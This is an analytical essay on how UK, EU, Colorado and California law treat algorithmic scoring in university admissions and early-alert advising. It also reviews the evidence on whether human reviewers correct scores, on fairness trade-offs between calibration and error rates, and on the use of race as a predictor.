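Parliament didn't define meaningful involvement, but the Act requires organisations to consider how far a decision relies on profiling, and lets ministers make regulations about which cases count. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, says the person involved should understand the system's logic and limits, take account of the relevant data, and have the authority to change the decision. This must happen for every decision, not just in spot checks, and before the decision takes effect. Designing the system doesn't count as involvement, because that happens long before anyone's case comes up.

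The last point matters for the 300 unread applications. An admissions director may have thought hard about where to stop reading, but the draft treats that choice as part of the design. ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) gives a similar example of a hospital that triages patients by predicted risk level. Without meaningful human involvement, the triage is an automated decision. A UK university could still keep its cut-off, but it would have to provide the safeguards.

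In the ICO's guidance, the closest example to an early alert is a clocking-in system that flags an employee who is often late. A manager reviews the data before issuing a warning, which the ICO treats as meaningful human involvement. An adviser who looks at a student's record before phoning is doing much the same. When a message is sent automatically, no one reviews the record first, so whether the safeguards apply depends on the message's effect on the student. The guidance lists access to education among the interests to consider. It also says that the same decision can affect some people greatly and others hardly at all. If an organisation can't confidently tell them apart, it should apply the safeguards to everyone.

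The essay scorer is a harder case. The ICO warns that an organisation that misidentifies the decision may also misjudge whether a person was involved in it. People are clearly involved in admitting the applicant, but not in the smaller decision about whether the essay gets a second reading. Missing a second reading probably isn't significant on its own, though it could be for a borderline applicant.

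The draft could leave a large gap because a system that automatically applies a simple rule already set by a person doesn't count as making a decision. The ICO's example is a shop that accepts only certain payment cards. The rules might therefore not cover a university that automatically rejects everyone below a published grade, though they would cover one that rejects everyone below a model's score. APB might not have been covered either, since its criteria were set by law. Treating a published grade requirement more leniently than a prediction is defensible because applicants can see the requirement in advance, but nobody looks at the rejected applicants in either case.

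None of this guidance is final. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) presents it as a consultation draft that will inform a statutory code. The Information Commission replaced the ICO on September 30, 2026, and its *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published that November, still described the Commission's guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming.

### Education in the EU's AI Act

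The EU's AI Act of 2024 starts from what a system is for. It lists certain uses as high-risk and places duties on the companies that provide such systems and the organisations that deploy them, whether or not a person makes the final decision. Its education entries cover systems intended to:

- determine access or admission to educational institutions, or assign people to them
- evaluate learning outcomes, including when the results steer a student's learning
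- assess what level of education a person should receive or will be able to access
- monitor students for prohibited behaviour during tests

A listed system can be exempt from high-risk status if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. It must also have a limited task, such as a narrow procedural one or preparatory work for an assessment. Georgia Tech's transcript tool might qualify, because copying grades into a database is procedural.

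The exemption does not cover a listed system that profiles people, which is always high-risk. The Act takes its definition of profiling from the GDPR, where it means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their behaviour, reliability or performance at work. A model that ranks applicants by their chance of admission almost certainly does this. The admission score is therefore high-risk even if officers read all 1,000 files, which makes the Act much broader than Article 22.

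The essay scorer is probably high-risk too. It gives each essay its own mark, which can remove the need for a second human reading. This weakens the case its provider could argue, that the scorer only checks a human reader and so falls under the exemption, which covers some tools that detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions. The exemption also isn't available if the scorer evaluates a personal aspect of the applicant, as judging their writing seems to do. The argument about personal aspects is weaker here than for the admission score, because the essay scorer evaluates a text and not a whole record.

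Early alerts fit the list badly because none of the entries mentions dropping out. A model that predicts who will fail a course comes close to evaluating learning outcomes, especially if the result changes what the student studies next, but a model that predicts who will run out of money does not. If a risk score does fall under one of the entries, it is still high-risk when an adviser is involved, because predicting a student's behaviour is profiling. An alert that simply goes off after two missed assignments probably isn't covered, because the Act's definition of AI excludes systems that only execute rules written by people.

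The duties for these uses were due to begin on August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). Until then, applicants in the EU challenging an automated rejection have to rely mainly on Article 22 and national law.

### Colorado and California

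Colorado's legislature passed a broad AI law in 2024 and then replaced it, so older descriptions of the law are out of date. The governor signed the new act on May 14, 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *Colorado Enacts New ADMT Law Replacing Colorado AI Act* (2026). The act, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to decisions made on or after January 1, 2027.

The act covers technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision, including decisions about education enrolment and opportunities. An output materially influences a decision if it is more than a minimal factor and affects the outcome. It can do this by ranking or scoring people, or by meaningfully changing how someone makes the decision. This definition covers a good deal of decision support, clearly including the sorted applications. The essay scorer probably qualifies too, since its score determines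 whether a second person reads the essay, though a court might want proof that this affected the outcome.

The act excludes "administrative routing" and "customer service triage", but only when they are routine processes that don't materially influence selection or access. An admissions office that tries to claim this exclusion for its ranking of applicants should therefore fail. The act has a similar exclusion for routine student support, so it doesn't cover an alert that leads to a phone call. It would cover the risk score behind that alert if a university used the score to keep students out of a competitive major. The act also doesn't cover a spreadsheet formula without machine learning if staff analyse the results themselves, even if the formula ranks applicants much as a model would.

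It is unclear whether Colorado's public universities have to comply. The duties on users of these systems apply to a "person doing business in Colorado", and the act doesn't expressly include or exclude state institutions. Several clauses suggest that legislators expected public education to be covered. These clauses let institutions subject to the federal student-records law use their existing procedures, and one refers to a "district complaint or appeal process", which makes little sense for a private company. The attorney general, who alone can enforce these duties, has until January 1, 2027 to adopt rules on notices and human review, and may also clarify what counts as material influence.

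California's privacy regulator has written narrower rules. Rijo reports that the state approved them in September 2025 and that the duties for automated decisions begin on January 1, 2027. These duties apply when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They do not apply if a person can interpret the system's output, considers it alongside other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. Admission to an academic programme counts as a significant decision under the rules.

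California's rules on automated admissions decisions make no difference to most students, because the state's privacy law regulates only businesses that operate for the profit of their owners. It doesn't cover the University of California, the California State University or non-profit colleges such as Caltech and Stanford. It does cover a for-profit college that is large enough or handles enough people's data.

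### The tests compared

The table assumes that each law reaches the university concerned.

| Test | Essay scorer beside a human reader | Score that leaves 300 applications unread | Early alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22: solely automated, with a legal or similarly significant effect | Probably outside | Prohibited unless an exception applies | Outside if an adviser decides; an automatic reminder usually has too small an effect |
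| SCHUFA: others draw strongly on the score | Depends on how much the score affects admission | Met | Not met by a phone call; could be met if the score decides funding |
| French admissions law since 2018: no decision on an application by algorithm alone | Allowed if a committee assesses the application | Not allowed | Doesn't apply |
| UK law since February 2026: no meaningful human involvement in a significant decision | Probably outside, less clearly for borderline applicants | Usually allowed, with safeguards | Outside if an adviser reviews the case first; an automatic message counts only if its effect is significant |
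| EU AI Act, from December 2027: listed use, with no exemption for profiling | Probably high-risk | High-risk, even if people read every file | Unclear for a model; probably outside for a simple rule |
| Colorado, from January 2027: materially influences a consequential decision | Probably covered | Covered | Outside unless the score affects access to an opportunity |
| California, from January 2027: replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | Probably outside | Covered, but only at for-profit colleges | Outside |

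## Whether human review changes the outcome

Many of these laws are stricter when nobody reviews a system's output, and universities often defend their systems by pointing to the people who do. Both positions rely on the argument that a human reviewer makes a scoring system safe. The argument has four steps:

1. The reviewer sees more than the model does.
2. The reviewer notices when the score is wrong.
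3. The reviewer is free to depart from the score.
4. The reviewer does depart from it when there is good reason to.

Review corrects a wrong score only if all four steps work. If a model gave 100 students a wrong score, and each step worked for 80 percent of the students who got through the step before, review would correct only about 41 of the 100 scores. The argument also assumes that a reviewer who departs from a score makes the decision better, which isn't always true.

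### What reviewers know that the model doesn't

The admissions officers in Lee and colleagues' study could read recommendation letters, which were not included in the models' data. The evidence from advising is richer. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) analysed the records of five Georgia State advisers, covering 5,269 meetings with students and 1,888 written comments. One student had a health condition and needed classrooms close together. Another was moving between friends and relatives because the family had lost its home, and a third had enrolled mainly to please a father who had been unable to attend college. A model that uses grades and financial records is unlikely to detect any of this.

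It is harder to establish whether acting on this knowledge helped. Schechtman and colleagues call an adviser's action expertly targeted if it meets three conditions:

- The student is more likely to do well with the action than without it.
- The adviser took the action because of something the model couldn't see.
- The action helps more because of that same thing, so it would do less for another student with an identical record.

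Data on students' records, advisers' actions and later results provably can't show by themselves whether human review changes the outcome, however much data there is. Suppose 100 students have identical records. An adviser suggests a lighter timetable to 50 of them, and 40 of those get good grades, compared with 20 of the other 50. Perhaps the adviser learned in conversation which students were overloaded, and the lighter timetable helped them. Or perhaps the best-organised students asked for timetable advice and would have done well anyway. Both explanations fit the same numbers. To tell them apart, someone would have to vary the advice at random or find out why the adviser gave it.

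The researchers therefore tested a weaker claim, that the advisers' actions carried information about results beyond what was in students' records at enrolment. They paired students whose records were nearly identical, then repeatedly swapped the advisers' recorded actions within pairs at random. If the claim were false, the swaps should have made no systematic difference, but they did for five of the 20 types of action. Three of the five, such as telling a student to correct a schedule, were associated with worse results, probably because advisers took those steps with students already in trouble. The five types made up 5,615 of 8,385 recorded actions, so the paper estimates that two-thirds of interventions were "plausibly" expert.

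That estimate is generous. It counts every use of a type of action that passed the test, including schedule recommendations, which advisers made to most students by default. Students who ask about next term's schedule probably already intend to come back, whatever the adviser says. Because the pairs were matched only on records from enrolment, an adviser who just reacted to last term's grades could also pass the test, even though an early-alert system has those grades too. Advisers gave a reason for asking a student to book an appointment in 166 cases, and in 109 of them the reason was low engagement. This often meant a missed appointment, which software could easily log.

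The written comments are more convincing than the statistics, and they support the claim that advisers know things the software doesn't. But the researchers had no record of the risk scores the advisers saw, so the study can't show whether an adviser ever looked at a score and decided it was wrong.

### Noticing that a score is wrong

Automation bias can lead people to follow bad advice even when the information to catch the mistake is available, or to miss a problem because the system raised no alert. In advising, the second error is harder to detect because the adviser receives no alert about a student whom the model wrongly ranks as safe.

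Lee and colleagues also describe experiments in which people stopped trusting an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even though it still did better than the human alternative. So a reviewer may trust a score too much or too little, and neither helps them tell which scores are wrong.

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 528 people screened CVs for 16 occupations. In each round, participants had four minutes to read a job description and five CVs and choose three candidates to interview. The researchers matched the quality of the competing candidates and used names and club memberships to signal race. Without AI recommendations, or with balanced ones, participants chose white and non-white candidates at about the same rate. When the recommendations favoured one group, participants also favoured it, up to 90 percent of the time. Hiring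 experience made no detectable difference, and even people who thought the recommendations were poor sometimes followed them.

The set-up made it easy for participants to defer. Four minutes allows less than 50 seconds for each CV, and no real job was at stake. Because the candidates were equally good, participants also had no strong reason to reject any one recommendation. Each choice looked reasonable by itself, and the bias appeared only across many choices. The same could easily happen in a university, where an officer who accepts a model's preference between two similar applicants may never see enough of the pattern to object.

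In another experiment, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a fair or a biased AI. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2024) reported that the professionals largely ignored the advice, while EU Policy Lab (2025) emphasised that they were just as likely to follow it whether or not the AI was fair. Both can be true if the professionals rarely followed the advice and did not distinguish fair advice from biased advice. EU Policy Lab (2025) also reported that the fair AI reduced gender bias in the decisions, so the advice had some influence.

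Some professionals are better at rejecting incorrect algorithmic advice in their own jobs. Lee and colleagues cite work by De-Arteaga and colleagues showing that staff at a child welfare hotline were less likely to follow a risk score when the system had displayed an incorrect one. They also cite Sele and Chugunova, who found the opposite among people monitoring automated recommendations, who intervened less often when the recommendations were least accurate. The hotline staff had information about the family that they could check the score against.

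Language models add errors that a reviewer can't detect from one essay and its score, because a low score could mean a weak essay or a harsh model. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared several models that mark essays and found that two of them could match human marks equally well and still differ by up to 219 points out of 1,000 on the same essays, because one was much harsher. Updating a model to a newer version moved scores by up to 13 percent of the scale. On Virginia Tech's 12-point scale, a 219-point difference would be about two and a half points, which is more than the gap that triggers a second human reading. Virginia Tech's model may not have this problem, since 219 points was the largest gap found and the university trained its model on its own essays.

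There is still little direct evidence on how well people check language models' marks. In *Human or AI?* (2025), teachers saw ten pieces of student design work, each with a mark from an AI, a mark from a teaching assistant and a mixture of the two, without knowing which was which. More of them preferred the assistant's mark for six pieces and the AI's for four. A reviewer who agrees with an AI mark may therefore think it is right, so a high rate of agreement doesn't prove that reviewers are deferring to the AI. But ten pieces are far too few to show which marker is better, and the teachers had several marks to compare, while a reviewer may see only the AI's.

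Students may also catch errors. One teacher quoted in *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (2025) had students who couldn't understand why the AI gave them positive comments and a low score, a mismatch they could notice only because they saw both.

### Being free to disagree

Most universities that describe their systems say staff can override a score, but staff may still have reasons not to. If agreeing takes one click and disagreeing takes a written justification, a busy reviewer will probably agree more often. A reviewer can also be blamed personally for an override that turns out badly, whereas one who followed the score can blame the system.

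Reviewers don't always give in to these pressures. The hotline staff departed from wrong scores even though an override needed a supervisor's approval. Lee and colleagues summarise research by Stevenson and Doleac on sentencing in Virginia, which found that judges gave longer sentences to people with higher risk scores but were often lenient with young defendants, and relied less on the scores over time. Judges, however, have unusually secure jobs and a strong tradition of independence, which a temporary application reader with a daily quota lacks.

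The number of cases reviewers must get through may matter most to whether they change the outcome. Ben Green, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, told the Financial Times that "the human overseers are on a tight schedule" and have many cases to review (Ford School, 2025). Reviewers with two minutes per file, for example, can disagree with the algorithm but don't have time to find a reason to.

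### Whether a better score gets an applicant in

The best test of whether reviewers follow admission scores is a field experiment by Lee and colleagues. They scored all 19,545 applications with their two admission models and chose at random which model's score the officers saw. The officers didn't know which model a score came from. The experiment relied on predictive multiplicity, which means that similarly accurate models can score the same applicant differently. This let the researchers vary the scores without knowingly disadvantaging real people, as they would have by showing officers artificially high scores for some applicants and artificially low ones for others.

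The models placed 14,305 of the applicants in different deciles, typically about two apart. For each of these applicants, the officers were randomly shown either the better or the worse score, so comparing the two groups shows how much the score affected admission.

| Model that gave the higher score | Applicants | Admitted when officers saw the lower score | Admitted when officers saw the higher score | Difference in percentage points (standard error) |
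|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 7,166 | 4.20% | 4.48% | 0.29 (0.48) |
| Model 2 | 7,139 | 3.71% | 4.27% | 0.56 (0.46) |
| Both groups together | 14,305 | 3.96% | 4.38% | 0.42 (0.33) |

The estimated effect of showing the better score was a 0.42 percentage point increase in the chance of admission (standard error 0.33). The 95 percent confidence interval runs from –0.23 to 1.07 points and includes zero, so the experiment didn't detect an effect.

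Only about 4 percent of these applicants were admitted, so an effect of one percentage point would be large in relative terms. At the top of the interval, the better score would raise an applicant's chance from about 4 percent to 5 percent, an increase of more than a quarter. Across all 14,305 applicants, that would mean about 150 offers on top of roughly 570. At the bottom of the interval, the better score would slightly reduce the chance of admission, to about 3.7 percent. The experiment therefore shows that officers did not simply follow the score, but it does not rule out an effect that many applicants would care about.

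Two further checks are mostly reassuring. Among the 3,561 applicants who got different scores from the two models, including at least one 9 or 10, the average effect was again close to zero. The effect also didn't grow steadily with the gap between the scores. Three of the 12 comparisons by size of gap were statistically significant, which is more than chance would normally produce, but applicants did worse in two of them when officers saw the higher score, and better in the third. It's hard to think of a way officers could use the scores that would produce this pattern.

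Lee and colleagues offer two explanations for the small effect. Officers may have given the score little weight, or they may have used it but treated a difference of a band or two as unimportant. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and the difference matters for oversight. If officers mostly ignored the score, its errors did little harm, but not because officers caught them. An office that relied more on the same score might get a very different result.

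Admission rates rose steadily with the score band that officers saw, which Lee and colleagues take as a sign that the scores were a meaningful input. But the models predicted whom the office would admit, so a similar pattern would appear even if officers never looked at the scores.

Every application in the experiment carried a score, so the effect of having a score at all remains untested at this admissions office. Adding scores could change how long officers spend on a file, or which parts they read, regardless of which model produced the scores. To measure this, a university would have to leave the score off a random set of files. Lee and colleagues describe a similar trial in US courts, run by Imai and colleagues, in which giving judges a pretrial risk assessment had little overall effect on their decisions.

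The setting probably also helped. The officers were experienced, and their office presented the score as a rough guide to where to direct attention, not as a cut-off. The CV screeners in Wilson and colleagues' experiment were given explicit recommendations and four minutes, and had no responsibility for the result. The two studies differ in too many ways to show which condition matters most.

### Whether students do better

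Even if reviewers change outcomes, they may not improve them. Lee and colleagues cite two studies with contrasting results. Cheng and colleagues studied child welfare screening in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, and found that staff judgement narrowed the gap between the rates at which Black and white children were referred for investigation, from 20 percent under the algorithm alone to 9 percent. But in Kentucky, Albright found that judges were more likely to override a recommended bail default and impose harsher conditions when the defendant was Black. In hiring, *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) describes a study of 15 service-sector firms by Hoffman and colleagues, in which managers who more often made exceptions to a job test's results tended to make worse hires.

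The largest test in higher education is the trial of Monitoring Advising Analytics to Promote Success (MAAPS), which produced the advising records discussed above. The analysis covered 10,037 low-income or first-generation students at eleven large public universities in the US. Half, chosen at random, got a dedicated adviser who followed up early alerts and regularly reviewed their degree plans. The others got their university's usual advising. *MAAPS Advising Experiment*, Ithaka S+R's independent evaluation, reports the results after six years.

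| Outcome after six years | Ordinary advising | MAAPS advising |
|---|---|---|
| Graduated, all 11 universities | 70% | 70% |
| Graduated or still enrolled, all 11 universities | 77% | 76% |
| Graduated, Georgia State | 61% | 68% |
| Graduated or still enrolled, University of California, Riverside | 85% | 80% |

The programme had no detectable effect overall, but at Georgia State it raised the graduation rate by seven percentage points, with a 95 percent interval of roughly one to 13. The gain was concentrated among Black students, whose graduation rate rose from 55 to 70 percent, while other students' rate barely changed. Georgia State's alert models don't use race, but Black students in the programme had somewhat more contact with advisers.

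The Riverside result is weaker evidence of harm than it looks. Graduation rates were almost the same in the two groups. Most of the difference came from students who hadn't graduated but were still enrolled in spring 2022, 38 in the ordinary group and 20 in the MAAPS group. The p-value was 0.060, so a gap at least this large would appear about 6 percent of the time if the programme had no effect. The evaluators counted any p-value below 0.10 as significant. At that threshold, testing two outcomes at 11 universities would produce about two significant results by chance alone, and the evaluators found two.

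That count also applies to Georgia State, though the result there is stronger and has more plausible explanations. Georgia State ran the programme for six years, while the other universities ran it for three. It already had central advising and good alert tools, and its MAAPS advisers replaced students' usual advisers instead of working alongside them. Some of the other universities had no working alert system for the first half of the programme, and six lost enough staff that caseloads rose well above the target.

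Caseloads also make the Georgia State result difficult to interpret. MAAPS advisers there had about 150 students each, while the university's ordinary ratio was about 300 to one, down from 700. The comparison group also got alerts and less intensive outreach. The seven-point gain may therefore come from smaller caseloads rather than from adding a person's judgment to a risk score. A university that buys the software to avoid hiring advisers shouldn't expect the same result.

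### The case against relying on oversight

Green (2021) argues that policymakers have relied on human review without checking that it works. The 41 policies on government algorithms that Green surveyed typically forbid fully automated decisions, insist that staff be able to override the output, or require human involvement to be meaningful. Green argues that people can't reliably do the job these policies give them, and that the promise of human review then makes faulty systems look acceptable and lets vendors and agencies avoid responsibility for the harm those systems cause.

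The second flaw is more serious for universities. Review that doesn't help wastes some staff time. But if a committee approves a weak model because it was promised human review, students may be worse off than without that promise, because the university might otherwise have rejected the model.

Under Green's proposal, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works before adopting one. The agency could go ahead only after the public had reviewed and approved its case through a democratic process. This approach is not widely used. Spatola (2026) notes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that keeping a person involved is quickly becoming the default safeguard in US public-sector policy.

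One objection to Green is that universities rarely have evidence that their existing procedures work either. The grant reviewers in Yusuf's study agreed only weakly with one another, and they did not have to prove their reliability first. Requiring such evidence only of the new system would protect a bad existing procedure. The objection has some merit, but it mainly supports testing both, which a university can do in a single trial by comparing decisions made with and without the score.

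The admissions experiment also complicates the claim that people can't oversee algorithms, since arbitrary differences in score didn't visibly affect decisions. But it doesn't refute Green, who calls for exactly this kind of evidence. The experiment supports only one office's use of one kind of score, so other universities can't use the result to justify their own systems.

### Measuring whether review is meaningful

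Meaningful human review requires information, time, competence and authority, and a university can measure all four.

| Requirement | What to measure | Reason to worry |
|---|---|---|
| Information | How often reviewers' reasons mention something the model didn't have | The reasons mostly restate the score |
| Time | Minutes spent on each case, and cases per reviewer | Reviewers spend less time than it takes to read the file |
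| Competence | How many planted errors reviewers catch in test files | They approve most of the wrong scores |
| Authority | The extra steps an override takes, and how often managers reverse one | Disagreeing takes much more effort than agreeing |

The test files should be copies or invented cases, so that no real student gets a wrong score. Very short times per case are more informative than long ones, because a file can stay open on a reviewer's screen while they do something else.

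Override rates are easy to collect but can mislead, because they don't distinguish errors that reviewers correct from errors they introduce. Suppose two reviewers separately check the same 1,000 recommendations from a model, 100 of which are wrong, and each overrides 10 percent of them. The first picks cases more or less at random, correcting 10 errors but reversing 90 correct recommendations, which raises the number of wrong outcomes to 180. The second corrects 80 errors and reverses 20 correct recommendations, which leaves 40 wrong outcomes. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* therefore recommends measuring how often reviewers correct errors and how serious those errors are, along with decision times and comparisons with people who work without the AI.

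Admissions decisions often have no agreed right answer to count errors against. A university can instead have a second person read a random sample of files blind, without seeing the score or the first decision, and compare the results. Two people will sometimes disagree even without a score, so the university also needs some files that both people read blind. If reviewers who saw the score differ from the blind readers mainly in the direction of the score, the score is influencing them.

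A small department can't learn much from comparing one year's decisions made with and without algorithmic scores. If about half of borderline applicants get in, comparing 1,000 decisions of each kind gives a margin of error of about four percentage points. With 100 of each, the margin is about 14 points, so only a very large effect would show.

The first score needs to be hidden from the second reader even if that reader is another AI. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) gave language models a randomly chosen earlier score along with the work to mark, and concluded that such scores compromise the models' independence. A simpler approach for human reviewers is to record their own judgement before they see the score. This loses some of the time the system saves, because reviewers have to read the file properly first.

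Other checks have to happen outside individual reviews. Advisers need to contact a random sample of the students the system didn't flag to find any it wrongly ranked as safe. Someone also has to re-mark the same essays regularly to find out whether an essay marker has become harsher. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, re-marking a fixed set of 20 essays caught four out of five such shifts.

Virginia Tech could give a random 1 percent of its essays a second human reading even when the AI agrees with the first reader. At two minutes an essay, this would take about 77 hours a year, compared with the 8,000 or more that the university expects to save. The second readings would show how often another person disagrees with the first reader when the AI does not.

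## Whether a prediction is a good ground for a decision

Careful review is a weak safeguard if the score gives reviewers a bad reason to act. Whether a score is a good reason depends on three questions:

- Is it accurate, meaning that its predictions mostly come true?
- Is it fair between groups, such as Black and white students?
- Does acting on it help?

A score can accurately predict which students will leave but be a poor guide to which of them a given intervention would help. A model might predict perfectly which students will leave because they can't pay their rent, but a phone call about study skills wouldn't keep any of them enrolled.

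### Calibration and error rates

A risk score is calibrated if the risks it predicts match how often the outcome occurs. For example, about 20 percent of the students it gives a 20 percent risk of leaving should leave. If this holds within each group, a given score means the same risk whichever group a student belongs to. Error rates measure how many of the students who stayed had been flagged as likely to leave (false alarms), and how many of those who left had not been flagged (missed cases).

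In this invented example, a model gives each student a risk of either 20 or 60 percent, and the university flags everyone at 60.

| | Students living on campus | Commuters |
|---|---|---|
| Scored 20% | 75, of whom 15 leave | 50, of whom 10 leave |
| Scored 60% and flagged | 25, of whom 15 leave | 50, of whom 30 leave |
| All who leave | 30 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| False alarms among those who stay | 10 of 70 (14%) | 20 of 60 (33%) |
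| Missed cases among those who leave | 15 of 30 (50%) | 10 of 40 (25%) |

The score is perfectly calibrated for both commuters and students who live on campus. But among students who stay, commuters are more than twice as likely as those living on campus to have been false alarms, and among students who leave, those living on campus are twice as likely as commuters to have been missed. The gaps appear because a larger share of commuters are at high risk, so a larger share of the commuters who stay had high scores.

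Suppose the university removes the flag from 25 of the 50 flagged commuters at random. Their false-alarm rate falls to 17 percent, close to the rate for students on campus. But their rate of missed cases rises from 25 to 63 percent, and 25 commuters lose a call that anyone on campus with the same score would get. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) cites proofs that this conflict is general. When groups leave at different rates, a calibrated score can't also give them equal error rates unless it predicts perfectly.

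A university therefore has to choose which kind of fairness matters more for each use. If a flag brings help, students on campus have the stronger complaint, because the system misses half of those who leave, but commuters have the stronger complaint if a flag disadvantages the students who receive it.

### Who gets wrongly predicted to fail

*Inside the Black Box* (Gándara, Anahideh and colleagues, 2023) is the main study of these gaps in US higher education. It used data from a national study of people who were in tenth grade in 2002, limited to those who went on to a four-year college. The researchers trained four common kinds of model on 27 predictors, including grades, family background and high school features, to predict who would earn a bachelor's degree within eight years of finishing high school. The models were right about 77 percent of the time on average.

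The table shows the errors of one of them, a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees.

| Group | Earned a degree | Graduates wrongly predicted to fail | Non-graduates wrongly predicted to succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 73% | 6% | 73% |
| White | 72% | 12% | 65% |
| Hispanic | 63% | 21% | 28% |
| Black | 56% | 19% | 33% |

Combined, the columns above imply that this model was right about roughly 73 to 76 percent of students in every group, although Gándara and colleagues describe the models as less accurate for Black and Hispanic students. The groups differed in the direction of the errors, which much more often favoured white and Asian students. For white students, the model was barely more accurate than assuming that everyone would graduate, which would have been right 72 percent of the time.

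Some of the gap would appear even with a calibrated score, as it did for the commuters. The exact percentages may not carry over, because the students in this study are now about 40 and a university would normally train a model on its own recent records. The pattern probably would carry over, since most of the earlier studies Gándara and colleagues review also found more false predictions of failure for racially minoritized students.

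They then tried four standard corrections:

- Reweighting gives successful students from disadvantaged groups more influence during training. It made little difference.
- A disparate impact remover alters other inputs, such as native language, so that they reveal less about a student's race. It narrowed the gaps, especially for Black students.
- Exponentiated gradient reduction builds a fairness requirement into the training itself. It worked best overall, but gaps remained.
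- A meta-fair classifier also works during training. It narrowed the gaps in error rates, but not the gap in how many students the model predicted would graduate.

The weak result for reweighting suggests that a shortage of successful Black and Hispanic students in the data isn't the main problem. Anahideh told Education Week (2024) that "there isn't one unique solution to address the bias." College entrance test scores pose one difficulty because they strongly predict later achievement but are also closely linked to race.

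The first three corrections lowered accuracy by at most one or two percentage points, so a university can't easily justify leaving the gaps by arguing that narrowing them would ruin the model. The meta-fair classifier raised accuracy by 10 to 17 points. That is surprising for a method that adds constraints, and other researchers should reproduce the result before a university relies on it.

### Race as a predictor

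In 2021 The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, reported that several large public universities were using race to predict which students would drop out. The scores came from EAB's Navigate software (later Navigate360). According to The Markup's *Texas A&M Drops “Race” from Student Risk Algorithm Following Markup Investigation* (2021), the software rated Black students high risk at two to four times the rate of white students. Race was among the most influential inputs at several universities, and administrators at some, including Texas A&M, hadn't known the models used it.

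A gap in ratings doesn't prove that the scores were wrong, since a perfectly calibrated score flagged the commuters in the example above at twice the rate of students on campus. The stronger criticism is that the software showed advisers a student's risk of dropping out of a chosen major and, in a feature called Major Explorer, how that risk might fall in another one. Experts told The Markup that this was likely to push Black students out of science and mathematics. Even an accurate forecast that a student is more likely to finish a different degree is a poor reason to give up chemistry if the chemistry department could fix the cause of the difference.

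Texas A&M took the scores off advisers' screens and asked EAB for new models without race. The University of Houston changed nothing, and the University of Massachusetts Amherst appeared to hide the scores from some users. EAB said its customers had different views on demographic data and that it was reviewing the issue with them. It is unclear how many universities still include race in their models. The US Supreme Court's June 2023 ruling against race-conscious admissions made the use of race in admission scores much harder to defend, but the case did not concern advising.

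Removing race from a risk score may change little. Iris Palmer of New America told The Markup that models can infer race from combinations of postcode, high school and family income. Gándara and colleagues cite a study at a large research university in which racial gaps in dropout predictions largely persisted when race and other sensitive attributes were left out of the model. In another study, at Virginia's community colleges, leaving out such attributes changed accuracy by less than 1 percent.

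The same problem arises before anyone applies. Jaquette and Salazar (2026) studied the lists of prospective students that colleges buy. They use the term "racialized inputs" for search filters that correlate with race because disadvantaged groups have historically been excluded from what the filters measure. A filter for advanced coursework, for example, would leave out students whose schools never offered any.

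In admissions, removing race can matter more. Earlier research at the university that Lee and colleagues studied found that removing race from an applicant-ranking model made the top-ranked pool less diverse without meaningfully improving its academic merit, and made outcomes more arbitrary for most applicants. The difference probably arises because the admission model was trained to predict decisions from years when officers could consider race, so removing race changes whom it ranks highly. A university that wants a diverse class therefore can't assume that a model without race is neutral, and may have to pursue diversity by other lawful means, such as recruiting at more schools.

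### When an accurate score doesn't help

Wang and colleagues discuss an argument by Kleinberg and others that some decisions need only a good prediction. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella just needs to know whether it will rain, because carrying one doesn't affect the weather. But an adviser phones a student to change what happens, so the university also needs to know whether the call will work. For example, a student who plans to move to another city may be very likely to leave, but the university may have almost no chance of changing that.

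Past help can also distort predictions. Wang and colleagues describe a hospital model that rated patients with asthma as less likely to be readmitted. Their risk was lower because doctors had sent them to intensive care, where they got better treatment. If a university has phoned struggling students for years, a model trained on its records could wrongly rate such students as low-risk, and the university could then stop phoning them.

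The best long-term evidence comes from schools. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department ran the Dropout Early Warning System, which used more than 40 facts about each middle school student to predict whether they would finish high school on time. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, compared its predictions with the outcomes of about 215,000 students. They found that 97 percent of the students labelled low risk graduated on time, compared with 83 percent of the moderate-risk group and under 70 percent of the high-risk group.

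The system thus sorted students well, but its scores weren't calibrated. They understated most students' chances of graduating, especially those of white students. White students with a predicted chance of about 35 percent graduated at the same rate, 80 percent, as non-white students with a predicted chance of about 60 percent. A school that helped students in order of their scores, starting with the lowest, would have reached these white students before the equally at-risk non-white students, who could have missed out on help because their scores were more accurate.

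Perdomo and colleagues tested whether the high-risk label helped students by comparing those just on either side of the system's cut-off. These students were almost identical, but only those on one side got the label and priority for support. The label raised the chance of graduating on time by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from –2 to 11.6. A gain of five points would be valuable, roughly the difference between a school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th, but the data are also compatible with no effect. The method covers only students near the cut-off, so the label may have worked better or worse for those at much higher risk.

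Schools may not have known what to do with the label. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the state gave schools no prescriptive guidelines for acting on the scores and didn't systematically record what schools did. As a result, nobody can tell whether the help failed or was never given. Universities can avoid this by recording each alert and the adviser's response. They also need a comparison group, as in the MAAPS advising trial.

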